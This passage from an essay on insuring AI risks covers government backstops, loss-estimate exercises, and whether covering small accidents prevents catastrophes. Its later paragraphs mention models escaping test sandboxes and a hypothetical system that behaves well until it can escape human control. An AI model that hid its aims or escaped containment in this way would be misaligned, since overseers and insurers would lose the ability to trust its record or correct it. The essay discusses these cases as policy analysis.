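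A free government backstop could do more damage in AI insurance than in terrorism insurance, because a lab has far more control over its models than a building's owner has over terrorists. Suppose a lab has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $100 billion disaster, and a safeguard costing $20 million a year would halve that chance. The safeguard would prevent $50 million of expected harm a year. If the lab pays only the first $10 billion of losses and the government covers the rest for free, the safeguard saves the lab just $5 million a year, less than it costs. If the government instead charges a fee equal to the expected cost of its share, and lowers the fee for labs with the safeguard, the lab saves the full $50 million.

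Refusing to offer a backstop wouldn't avoid this problem entirely, because labs may expect the government to rescue them anyway. A formal programme at least lets the government charge for that protection, but the charge would give labs a reason to adopt safeguards only if better safeguards lowered the price.

Each year, as part of the terrorism programme, the US Treasury asks insurers to estimate their losses from a particular imaginary attack. This exercise seems worth copying even without a backstop, and Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, argues that the government should run one for the most severe AI risks. Insurers' experience in the pandemic supports this. Trout reports that life insurers, which had planned for pandemics, coped fairly well with COVID-19. Business interruption insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns and suffered heavy losses. An exercise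 for AI could show insurers, before a model fails, how many of their customers depend on it.

### Whether insuring small losses prevents large ones

Trout and colleagues accept that no institution can insure against extinction, but suggest that covering risks correlated with it may help control them. This is plausible when small and large accidents have the same cause. A sandbox with an open internet connection can allow a minor break-in today and a much worse one once it holds a more capable model. An insurer that had to pay for the minor break-ins would have reason to require a check for open connections before each evaluation, and the same check could help contain the more capable model.

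Escapes from tests also seem to give plenty of warning, judging by the break-ins Anthropic disclosed and the incidents alleged in California's suit against OpenAI. Insurers could learn from such incidents if labs reported them, although many cause no loss anyone would claim for.

Other catastrophes may give no such warning. A criminal who uses a model to design a biological weapon may cause no insured losses before the attack. Preventing supplier mix-ups would not stop him, so an insurer could greatly reduce its everyday claims without making such an attack less likely.

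Small claims could even mislead insurers if a model hides its aims. Weil describes a system that serves its users faithfully until it can escape human control. Its claims record would be excellent, so an insurer that relied on past losses would charge little to cover it. Companies might also trust it with more important work, which would increase the harm it could do.

An insurer also spends money on the safeguards that reduce its own claims. Suppose a lab's insurer covers everyday accidents but excludes catastrophes. A filter that costs $5 million a year would prevent $20 million of everyday claims. Better containment would cost the same and prevent only $1 million of those claims. But it would also halve a 0.1% yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster, preventing $500 million of expected harm. The insurer has good reason to demand the filter but almost no reason to demand the containment.
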